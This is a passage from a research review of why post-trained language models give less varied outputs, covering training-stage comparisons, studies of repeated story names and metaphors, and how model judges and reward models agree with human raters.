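|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both model lines, variety dropped most at SFT, before the model had seen any preference comparisons. If preference training caused most of the narrowing, the largest drop should have come at DPO. This is the best evidence that preference training does not cause all of the narrowing, though it may still cause some.

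The percentages understate the effect of later stages, because those stages have less variety left to remove. DPO removed 23 of the 62 points that remained in the Instruct line, more than a third. On summaries of Reddit posts, the task Kirk and colleagues used, it removed about a quarter of the variety left after SFT, which agrees with their finding that preference training narrows summaries.

The drop of only 4 points during DPO in the Think line is also weak evidence that DPO is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that after the steep fall at SFT, the chosen and rejected answers were both close to what the model already wrote, so DPO had little to change. The two lines finished at almost the same level, so if SFT had removed less variety, DPO might have removed more. The two lines also used different preference data, and only the Instruct line's included pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The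 comparison therefore can't separate the effect of DPO's data from the effect of the model that DPO started with.

The Instruct line's 38-point loss at SFT is a net figure. The line starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 points, and a second round of SFT recovered 24 of them. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources. The new examples also left out the written reasoning and added new kinds of task, so the sources may not explain all of the recovery, but it shows that SFT can add variety as well as remove it.

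The 93% for RL-Zero is a weaker argument for reinforcement learning without preferences than it looks, because those models had changed little. On grade-school maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time, the RL-Zero models 50% to 61%, and the finished Think model 93%. Longer training of this kind can narrow a model. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with checkable rewards for 20 passes through its data. Between the fifth pass and the last, its success rate with one try on two hard tests barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeded fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

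### Imitating finished models

The models that wrote Olmo 3's SFT examples had been through post-training of their own, so some of the variety lost at SFT may be an indirect effect of preference training. If preference training made GPT-4's answers narrow, a model that learns to imitate them will pick up that narrowness during SFT, even though SFT involves no preference comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues did not test this inference. The SFT answers could also be narrow for other reasons, including that two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, supplied most of them.

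A direct test would repeat the SFT stage with human-written examples and change nothing else. The September 2026 paper *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* comes closest, because it measures what happens to variety when models imitate people. Its measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

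If people split evenly between two survey answers, C is 0.5. If a model gives one of the answers 90% of the time, its C is 0.82, and the ratio of the model's C to the human C is 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

The experiment used four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Each model answered questions from three large opinion surveys as a person from a given demographic group, and the researchers compared its answers with those of real respondents from that group. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1. After SFT on more than about 3,000 real answers, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller training sets could make the ratio worse, and on one survey Qwen3.5-2B's rose to 2.22 before coming back down.

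The paper also proves why enough data must work. For human responses p and model responses q,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

Minimising the SFT loss on human responses amounts to minimising this KL divergence, so a model that gets close enough to the human distribution must also have about the right collision probability. With limited data the error can go either way. Averaged over repeated training runs, the ratio for a single next-token choice is

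1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p(y)·b(y)) / C(p)

where b(y) is the average error in the model's probability for y. Random variation between runs and squared bias always push the ratio up. The last term is negative when the model underrates the answers people give most often, and it can be large enough to leave the model too varied.

So imitation does not inherently narrow a model, and its effect depends heavily on whom the model imitates. The ratio does not measure whether the model's opinions match the group's. If 70% of a group says yes and the model says yes 30% of the time, the ratio is still 1.

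On programming problems, both Qwen models' programs were more varied in structure than people's, and both Gemma models' were less varied. Training on human solutions moved all four models toward the human level. But the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of Qwen's extra variety may have been mistakes.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives

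Base models' outputs also differ partly because so many of them are wrong. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity among all 16 outputs and separately among only the correct ones. The part of the drop in diversity between training stages that also appears among correct outputs is a real loss of alternatives, and the rest comes from the model making fewer mistakes.

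The split varied widely by task. On the coding test HumanEval, less than 10% of the fall in variety came from correct programs becoming more alike. The base model's outputs were 0.41 apart on average, but its correct programs were only 0.12 apart, so they had little variety to lose. The corresponding share was 83% on instructions with checkable requirements and 57% to 64% on mathematics. These shares are approximate because measuring variety among correct outputs requires at least two per prompt, which limits the base model's sample to its easier problems.

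Losing alternative correct answers matters in practice because many systems sample several answers and take the most common one. Karouzos and colleagues compared a maths-trained RL-Zero model and the Think model with its written reasoning switched off. Each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems in one try. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse, and voting over 16 samples raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

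They had switched off the reasoning to see whether variety would return, and they conclude that it does not, but their results differ by task. On the Reddit summaries, semantic diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32. Quality also fell, and a model judge preferred the model's summary to the reference 12.5% of the time, down from 38%. Some of the new variety probably came from worse summaries.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured variety only among usable outputs. They gave Llama models at various stages of post-training 108 programming tasks that specify the input but leave the program's purpose open, and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input and returned something. Two valid programs counted as different if they gave different results. In its simplest form, the score is the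 number of distinct valid programs divided by 32.

Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models on this measure of effective diversity, by 0.77 standard deviations in code and 1.54 in stories. In code, the advantage came mainly from models trained with reinforcement learning, and DPO's gain over SFT was not statistically significant. Among valid programs alone, however, Shypula and colleagues found more repetition from the preference-tuned models than from the SFT models.

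Both results can be true. Suppose each model writes 32 programs. For an SFT model, 12 run and 10 of those are distinct, while for a preference-tuned model, 28 run and 16 of those are distinct. The second model scores 50% against 31%, although nearly half of its working programs are duplicates. A user who draws a fixed number of samples is better off with the second model, but one who can easily discard failures and keep sampling may prefer the first. The validity test is also lenient, because a program that only returns its input would pass.

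The story result depends more heavily on a model judge. GPT-4.1 mini graded the stories' quality and similarity, and the score multiplied the difference between two stories by both of their quality grades. Without this weighting, preference-tuned models were 2.39 standard deviations less diverse than SFT models, so their entire advantage in stories comes from the judge's quality grades.

### Stories and contested questions

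Because stories have no correct answer, Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the lost variety consisted of mistakes or valid alternatives. On the Vendi score, the base model's 16 stories per prompt were equivalent to 6.9 effectively different stories, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. GPT-4.1 mini still chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

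Most of the change in both variety and the judge's preference had happened by the end of SFT. At that point the effective number of stories was 2.9 in the Think line and 3.2 in the Instruct line, and the judge already preferred them to the base model's stories 97% and 93% of the time. A base model is easy to beat, since it may not treat the prompt as a request for a story at all. The high win rates show that post-training made the model far more useful to someone who wants one story, but they are little evidence of whether the story had to become so predictable.

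The loss was larger on PRISM, a prompt collection that includes contested questions about values. Both lines lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity, and the effective number of answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6. SFT accounted for 75 of those 78 points in the Think line and 65 in the Instruct line. Embeddings can't show which views disappeared. The contradiction score suggests that the Think model's answers still disagreed slightly more than they agreed, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether that reflected different positions or incoherence.

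Human ratings better indicate what preference training would reward in creative work. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) held small contests for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Each contest had five poems from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and five from each of two finished models built on it, Meta's chat model and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3. People recruited online compared pairs of poems, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate comparisons.

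The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. Preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly with originality (−0.08). The base model's poems typically ranked low on preference, but one still won a preference contest.

This is some of the more direct support for the idea that human comparisons pull writing toward something broadly agreeable, but it is thin. Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest, and the contests left out the SFT checkpoint, so we can't tell from them at which stage the poems became pleasant.

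### Random numbers and games

West and Potts did include the intermediate checkpoints in tests of randomness. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, every post-trained model was much further from an even spread than the base model, usually by a factor of ten or more. Of the post-trained models, the SFT checkpoint was closest to even. The post-trained models answered 7 most often, which is also a common choice among people who try to pick at random. The base model also answered 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin.

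When asked for ten numbers in a row, the post-trained models covered the range more evenly but tended to avoid repeats, whereas truly random sequences of this length most often contain three. People also avoid repeats, so in this task the models moved toward a human habit, even though it makes their answers less random.

Predictability makes a model easier to beat in some games. Each model played rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities and always played against its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

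| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | +71 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15 | +51 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | −21 | +6 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | −34 | −34 |

In hide-and-seek, SFT reduced variety by 45 points and DPO reduced it by another 36. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO reduced it about twice as much as SFT did. Preference training thus accounts for a larger share of the loss in these games than in Olmo 3's stories.

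A later experiment suggests that the two stages reduce variety in different ways. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, ran 15 tasks such as rolling a die or naming a random prime on checkpoints of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. They began the answer in 100 different ways, from a playful drum roll to a formal report of a calculation. The numbers that the base models gave most often changed with the opening. After SFT, every opening led to nearly the same distribution of answers, which resembled one that the base model already produced for some opening. DPO and reinforcement learning then made that distribution's most common answers even more likely.

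On this account, SFT settles which answers the model favours, and preference training makes it favour them more strongly. That fits the theory, in which optimal preference training only rescales the starting model's probabilities, so it cannot add answers that model never gives. However, Samanta and colleagues chose the matching base distribution after seeing the SFT results, as the closest of 100 candidates, so some resemblance was likely anyway. The pattern was also less clear for numbers from 1 to 500, where the later stages did not concentrate probability as expected.

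### Differences between simulated people

A model could give scattered answers to every question without representing any two people who think differently. To test for this, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, had models simulate 150 people and asked each simulated person twice which colour they associate with each of 199 words. If a population contains real differences of view, two people's answers should differ more than one person's two answers do.

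Human participants scored 15.8 on the resulting measure, and no model came near that. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts, a statistically reliable difference but only 3% of the human score. A second test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate the probability that the simulated people held more than one concept of each word. Preference tuning lowered the average probability by 0.08. The Gemma models were an exception in some conditions of both tests.

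The design provides less evidence about human preferences than the conclusion implies. Only one of the five preference-tuned models, Llama-Chat, had learned from human preferences, and its counterpart gave too many invalid answers to be usable in either test. All the remaining pairs involved AI-generated preferences. Some pairs were also separate fine-tunes of one base model instead of successive checkpoints, so they differed in more than the preference stage. Murthy and colleagues' results do suggest that most of the gap between models and people comes from something other than preference tuning, since the models without it also fell far short.

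### Sampling settings and the choice of models

All these comparisons depend on how the researchers sample. They usually control this with a temperature, T, which raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Karouzos and colleagues used T = 0.6 for every checkpoint, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. They found that the shared setting lowered the base model's semantic diversity by about 11%, far too little to explain a 62% loss.

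They did not report the same check for the tuned models, and a low temperature reduces the less common token's probability proportionally more when the distribution is already narrow. At T = 0.6, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes 66–34, so the less common token loses about a sixth of its probability. A 98–2 split becomes 99.85–0.15, a loss of more than nine-tenths. Using the same low temperature for both may therefore exaggerate the gap between base and tuned models, and people who use a chat assistant at a higher temperature may see more variety than these figures suggest.

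Measurements of the probabilities themselves get around part of this problem. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) calculates a branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

branching factor = e^(H/N)

Here H is the entropy of the model's whole response and N is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 2 means each step is about as uncertain as a coin toss. The paper compares base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on general-knowledge questions, text with set constraints, news and stories. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis that restates the work, tuning concentrates probability sharply in the early part of a response. If the first few words of a goldfish poem are almost fixed, later randomness can only vary a poem whose form is already set. The comparison is between base and finished models, so it does not show which training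 stage is responsible.

The evidence also comes from few models. West and Potts, Samanta and colleagues, and Shypula and colleagues all rely on Tulu 3, so their agreement partly reflects a single training recipe. Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 both come from the Allen Institute. None of these papers compares stages in a model with more than 70 billion parameters, and the companies behind the most widely used assistants do not release their intermediate checkpoints.

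## Sampling deployed models: repeated stories, metaphors and names

Anyone can send a finished model the same request many times and compare the answers, even without access to intermediate checkpoints. This can show whether models repeat themselves or one another, but it is weak evidence about what causes the repetition, because the answers reflect every stage of training.

### A hundred open-ended requests

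Much of the recent debate concerns the paper *Artificial Hivemind*, which tests models on requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers kept 37,426 short, harmless requests in English, then had GPT-4o pick out those with more than one good answer and reword any that were unclear. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 open-ended requests. Typical examples are "Write a May the 4th joke" and "Name one meaning of life."

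The main tests used 100 of these requests. Three people checked each request, and in 89% of cases a majority of them judged it open-ended. About a third of the ratings put the number of reasonable answers above 20, but almost a fifth put it below three, so some repetition was to be expected.

Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times, at a temperature of 1. For 79% of model-request pairs, the 50 answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Requests with more possible answers got only slightly more varied responses. Across 42 models, average similarity was 0.80 for requests that at least one rater thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the rest.

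Answers from different models were nearly as close, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o even used the same phrase, "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though that is less surprising because they have the same developer.

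The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When plotted in two dimensions, the 1,250 answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

*Artificial Hivemind* lists pretraining data, alignment, memorization and contamination with synthetic text as possible reasons for the repetition and similarity, but does not establish the cause. It leaves a comparison with base models to future work, so its generation results are evidence that finished models are repetitive and alike, but not that preference training made them so.

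### A stricter baseline

The paper compared its similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2 and are very easy to exceed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models using a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. It identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 label the idea in each answer.

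The median similarity between different ideas was 0.70 with the labels and 0.72 with the clusters. 20% to 32% of pairs of different ideas exceeded 0.8, the original paper's main threshold. In that paper, 61% of pairs of model answers exceeded it, even under a sampling method intended to increase variety. So the models' answers pass the threshold two to three times as often as different ideas would, but a score of 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

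Another of the original statistics looks weaker with a baseline. The researchers pooled all 1,250 answers to each request, took the 50 most similar, and found that these came from about eight different models. All 50 would come from one model if each model had a completely distinct style, and from about 22 models, as in a random draw, if nothing distinguished them. Eight is closer to one than to 22, although nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 human writers.

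The critique also rejects the two clusters of time metaphors. According to the labels, 90.2% of the original models' answers compared time to a river. The next most common comparison was to a thief, at 4.5%, and only 3.3% of answers compared time to weaving. A revision of *Artificial Hivemind* from October 2026 describes the clusters more cautiously, as two visually prominent regions of the plot. The correction makes the models look more repetitive on this request, since about 90% of the answers used the same metaphor. But time is an unusually favourable example for finding repetition, because individual models varied less on it than on any of the other 11 topics in the critique's own tests.

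The critique collected metaphors from 15 newer models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Metaphors from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, about the same as in the original paper, and 80.5% of the answers about time mentioned a river.

Neither paper compares the models with people, which is the most serious gap. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. The critique tried to crowdsource human answers to three of the requests, but did not use the submissions because language models were suspected of having written most of them. The evidence from Infinity-Chat therefore can't show whether models are less varied than people.

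### Are models converging over time?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend across 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 Infinity-Chat requests once and took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that involves listing unusual uses for ordinary objects such as a shoe or a hammer. The researchers grouped the models into nine successive release periods and, within each period, measured the embedding distance between answers from different providers' models.

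The average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last on the Alternate Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Infinity-Chat requests. To check that the trend did not depend on providers with many models, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each period, and the distance fell every time.

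The direction of the trend is well supported, but its meaning is less clear. Patel and colleagues treated each model's full list of uses for an object as one text. If newer models write longer lists, their embeddings could move closer together because the lists overlap more, even if the individual ideas are as varied as before. Patel and colleagues also go too far in suggesting that models are becoming less creative, because a group of models can become more alike while each one's ideas get better.

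The trend was also measured only with embeddings, which matched people's ratings of similarity less closely than other measures did in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. For similarity in meaning, embeddings had a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings, compared with 0.61 for matching the answers sentence by sentence. For similarity in form, the correlation was only 0.14 for embeddings, compared with 0.59 for checking whether both answers used lists.

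The paper then compared 18 models on 25 metrics. For each metric, it converted the typical distance between two models to a scale where 1 means their answers differ no more than two answers from the same model do, and 0 means they differ as much as random pairs of answers. Embedding similarity scored 0.91, overlap in wording between 0.34 and 0.51, and opening and closing phrases about 0.1. The paper concludes that models' answers have similar content but different wording.

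That conclusion depends partly on the scale. The random pairs mostly answer different requests, so their embeddings are very far apart, and any two answers to the same request look close by comparison. The result is less dramatic in raw distances. Answers from two different models are 0.176 apart on average, about three-quarters more than the 0.101 between answers from the same model.

The paper's comparison over time avoids this problem by using raw distances. It covers 15 open models from five families, one from each family per year from 2024 to 2026.

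| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | −10% |
| Use of lists | −40% |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | +10% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78% |
| Opening phrases | +85% |
| Closing phrases | +169% |

The first row is consistent with Patel and colleagues' results. Layouts have also become more alike across models, while details and phrasing have become less alike. If this applies to poems, more models now write about the goldfish's loneliness, but with different images and different offers of further help at the end. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 metrics that changed significantly. The trend is only descriptive because the models' sizes and designs also changed between years.

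The same paper has some of the most direct evidence on whether preference training makes different models more alike. It compared Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 after each stage of post-training. The embedding distance between the two models was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. DPO removed almost a third of the distance, and the models also became more similar in sentence content and shared wording. But their use of headers and their opening and closing phrases had become less similar by the end of training. Both models come from the Allen Institute, so their preference data may have had more in common than the data of two competing companies would.

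### Elias in the lighthouse

The repetition is easier to see in stories, because readers can recognise a name or a setting without embeddings. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model. They sent each model five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each.

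At least one of 11 words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. The 11 words also include the names Mara and Elara and jobs such as clockmaker, baker and librarian. "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret" is the title of 56% of Claude's stories.

Hamilton and Mimno chose the 11 words because they were common in these stories, so a high combined figure was partly guaranteed. The comparison with other texts is more informative. They counted the same words in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, in the web pages used to train Olmo 3's base model, and in its post-training data. A classifier identified the fiction in the last two. The table shows how often six of the 11 words occur per million words.

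| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

Elias is about 900 times rarer in published fiction than in the models' stories, so the models aren't reproducing the frequencies of published fiction. Rates are similarly low in amateur stories from a Reddit writing forum. The names are far more common in post-training data, but the models still use them much more often than that data does. Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, about 3,000 (just under 4%) contain any of the 11 words.

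That share rises from 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. But most of the lighthouse stories are in the SFT data, which has 2,092 of them, compared with 548 in the DPO data and 370 in the reinforcement learning data, so the rising share doesn't by itself show that preference training teaches the lighthouse story.

Hamilton and Mimno's DPO figure also counts only the accepted story in each pair, but DPO learns from the difference between the accepted and rejected stories. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, training on these pairs would do little to make the model mention them more. Similar rates are quite possible for a reasoning model like the one they sampled, because both answers in each of Olmo 3's reasoning pairs came from Qwen models.

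The low overall share may also be misleading. Most of the post-training stories derive from WildChat, and many are fan fiction about characters from games, cartoons and Japanese media. A model learns from these what to write when a user asks for those characters. Its response to a bare "Write a story" depends more on the examples that answer similarly vague requests, and lighthouses could appear in much more than 4% of those. Hamilton and Mimno did find that the lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction.

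They suggest that alignment steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the safe, generic stories, but they did not test this. They also did not sample Olmo 3's earlier checkpoints, which would show directly whether the name Elias appears after SFT or after DPO.

### Banning the favourite names

A larger study, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), looked only at names. It collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German from 20 models, counting variants of the same model separately. Each story had to include five given objects, so the requests were more specific than Hamilton and Mimno's. The names were still repetitive. For the average model, two characters picked at random from its stories shared a name 7.3% of the time.

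Elara was the most common name in English, at 18% of named characters. Jacob, the most popular name for babies born in the United States in 2008, had a share of 0.7%. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names was among the five most common registered names. In French, Leo led both lists, with 16.6% of characters and 0.7% of births. Birth registers are an imperfect standard for fiction, since fantasy novelists avoid ordinary names, but Hamilton and Mimno's comparison with novels gave a similar result.

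The models shared only some of their favourite names. Elara and Elias recurred across several developers' models, but Google's Gemma 3 favoured Tiber, GPT-5.4 Nano favoured Mira and DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured Leo. Repetition also varied widely. The chance of a shared name was 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues then tried to stop the repetition without retraining the models. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect. Giving each model a list of its 20 favourite names to avoid worked better, but the models soon began repeating other names. Gemma replaced Tiber with Hemlock and Fitzwilliam. Llama 3.3 70B, which had seldom named its characters, used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times in about 200 stories. The ban also made the names less realistic. The share of English names that appear in US birth records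 fell from 52% to 20%.

The method that worked was to have the model write the story with blanks for the names, have it propose five sets of names with a probability for each, and pick one set at random according to those probabilities. This alone cut the chance of a shared name by 89%. Also rejecting names that had already appeared too often increased the reduction to 95%, using about 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. So the models can produce many other names but rarely do so by default.

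Models also repeat ideas in their metaphors. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the most common idea for a topic accounted for 48% of the answers that Claude could classify. That share fell to about 34% when the prompt asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most language models would say. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and Claude could classify fewer of the answers.

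### Human consensus or house style?

The claim that outputs narrow toward a human consensus could mean that models write what most people would write, or that they write what most people find acceptable.

The river metaphor may fit the first meaning, but we can't be sure without human answers to compare. The stories don't fit it, because the models' choices are unusual for a human writer. Hardly any novelist names a character Elara, and few would set half their stories in lighthouses. These choices become tiresome only because the models repeat them so often.

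The second meaning is harder to rule out. A gentle story about an old lighthouse keeper could be a compromise, like the rhymed couplets that were no reader's favourite. A reader who wanted crime and one who wanted romance might both accept it. Human novels would then be a poor test, because novelists write for readers who chose the kind of book they write.

Settling this would require comparing reactions to lighthouse stories with reactions to other stories of similar quality, and the closest evidence comes from a very small test. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had three readers, one of them an author of the paper, compare ordinary stories with stories produced by their strictest naming method. The readers found the names produced by that method more natural in six comparisons, less natural in two and equally natural in four. They judged the ordinary stories more creative in seven of ten comparisons.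 Neither result is statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that readers like or dislike the models' usual names.

The evidence on sentence structure is clearer. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. These include rare word sequences, long stacks of nouns, nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it") and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail"). They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus essays and some chats from five smaller open models.

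All nine recent models used more rare word sequences and more lifeless subjects of this kind than human writers did. Some of the gap may reflect genre, because the human texts were film subtitles for chat and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange for coding. The models' essays are a fairer test, because students had written on the same topics. Models can also repeat a rare sequence. In one coding session, Claude Opus 5 used "verified red against" four times, and the phrase contains a word pair that never occurs in the human comparison text.

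Difficult sentences burden nearly every reader, so this style is neither what most people would write nor an obvious compromise between their tastes. Clark and colleagues suspect that it comes from training on mathematics and code, which rewards correct answers even if they are hard to read. To test part of this idea, they trained a small Qwen model to describe events in English, with a penalty for length. The model learned to drop optional words such as "that", including in some constructions it had not seen in training. The experiment shows that pressure to be brief can change a model's grammar, but not that it did so in commercial models.

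Other results are consistent with their suspicion. In the Olmo family, the difficult features became more common from the base model to the chat model to the reasoning model, but the chat and reasoning models also differ in their SFT and preference data, so the trend can't be attributed to one stage. Earlier research found that human feedback tends to reward longer answers, which would work against compression. The habit is also reversible, as Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

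Typicality bias, the raters' preference for familiar text, could easily make an old metaphor such as the river of time a model's answer nearly every time. But it can't explain why raters would favour Elara, a name they have probably never seen in a novel, or a sentence that most people find hard to read.

Typicality bias could still amplify a name that had become common for some other reason. Suppose that after SFT, a model calls its hero Elara in 3% of stories and uses each of 970 other names in 0.1%. If the strength of the bias, α, equals the KL coefficient β, the formula for typicality bias squares all the probabilities and rescales them. Elara's share then rises to 48%, because each of the other names started out much rarer. This calculation holds only if familiarity is measured by how likely the SFT model is to write something. Human raters would judge familiarity by their own reading,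 but a model judge trained on similar synthetic stories might well rate Elara as familiar.

On this account, the preference stage would strengthen a habit that came from SFT data, much as Samanta and colleagues found with dice rolls and random primes. This would produce a house style that companies share to the extent that they train on the same synthetic text. No one has yet tested this explanation for stories, although Olmo 3's public checkpoints and preference pairs would make a test possible.

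## Tests of model judgment: contested quality and opposing values

Models rate writing as well as produce it. When a reward model or a model judge is used in training, its ratings determine which outputs are reinforced. If models' ratings are more uniform than people's, preference training could narrow a model's outputs even where people's tastes vary widely. Researchers have tested for this uniformity by comparing models' ratings with people's. Related experiments test whether a model can still take a side it doesn't favour by default.

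### Ratings where people disagree

The second half of *Artificial Hivemind* compares people's ratings of responses with models' scores. For each of 50 of the paper's open-ended requests, 25 people scored each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of responses, which produced 31,250 labels in total. The model scores came from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges, including GPT-4o. The language models' scores were based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, so they weren't judgments of quality.

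Model scores tracked the average human rating less closely when responses were similar in quality or when raters disagreed. Both drops appeared in ratings of single responses and in comparisons of pairs. The researchers conclude that reward models fail to give equally good answers equal scores, so training overvalues one of them. In theory, even a small accidental gap in scores can make a model give the same answer almost every time if the KL coefficient is low.

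The correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion, though. A correlation falls whenever the range of the ratings shrinks, even if the judge is as accurate as before. Let r be the correlation over all responses, and let u be the standard deviation of the human ratings in a subset divided by their standard deviation in the full set. A judge whose errors stay the same size then has a correlation in the subset of

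u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

The researchers removed responses with unusually high or low ratings so that the rest would be similar in quality. If average ratings follow a bell curve, their strictest cut-off removes about 18% of the responses and leaves u at about 0.69. A judge's correlation of 0.60 would then drop to 0.46, even if its errors were no larger. Conversely, a wider range of scores raises correlations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, a 2026 paper on models' personality traits, warns that its own agreement figures benefit from a sample chosen to cover a wide range of scores.

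The result for disagreement has a similar problem. The researchers ranked responses by the entropy of their 25 ratings and kept the top 2% to 16%. Entropy is highest when raters use all five marks equally, which makes the average 3, so contested responses tend to have averages near the middle of the scale. This leaves a judge little variation to track. The averages are also less precise, with a standard error of about 0.28 points when the marks are evenly spread. The smallest group, 2% of 750 responses, has only 15 responses.

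The researchers got the same pattern with other ways of choosing the subsets, but any set of similar responses has a narrow range. A better check would correlate the ratings of one of the 25 people with the average of the other 24 on the same subset. If that correlation fell as far as the model judges' did, the responses would simply be hard to rank. Measuring each judge's error in points would also avoid the problem. The claim about equally good answers needs a more direct test, which would measure how widely a reward model's scores vary among responses that people rated the same.

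The six reward models also may not represent those that work best in training. They were among the top performers on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models with different reward models and had people compare the results. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results.

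### Do judges agree with each other more than with people?

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares model judges with individual people, which still needs to be done for the ratings in *Artificial Hivemind*. Three people and five model judges from different developers rated each answer to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

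| What they rated | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

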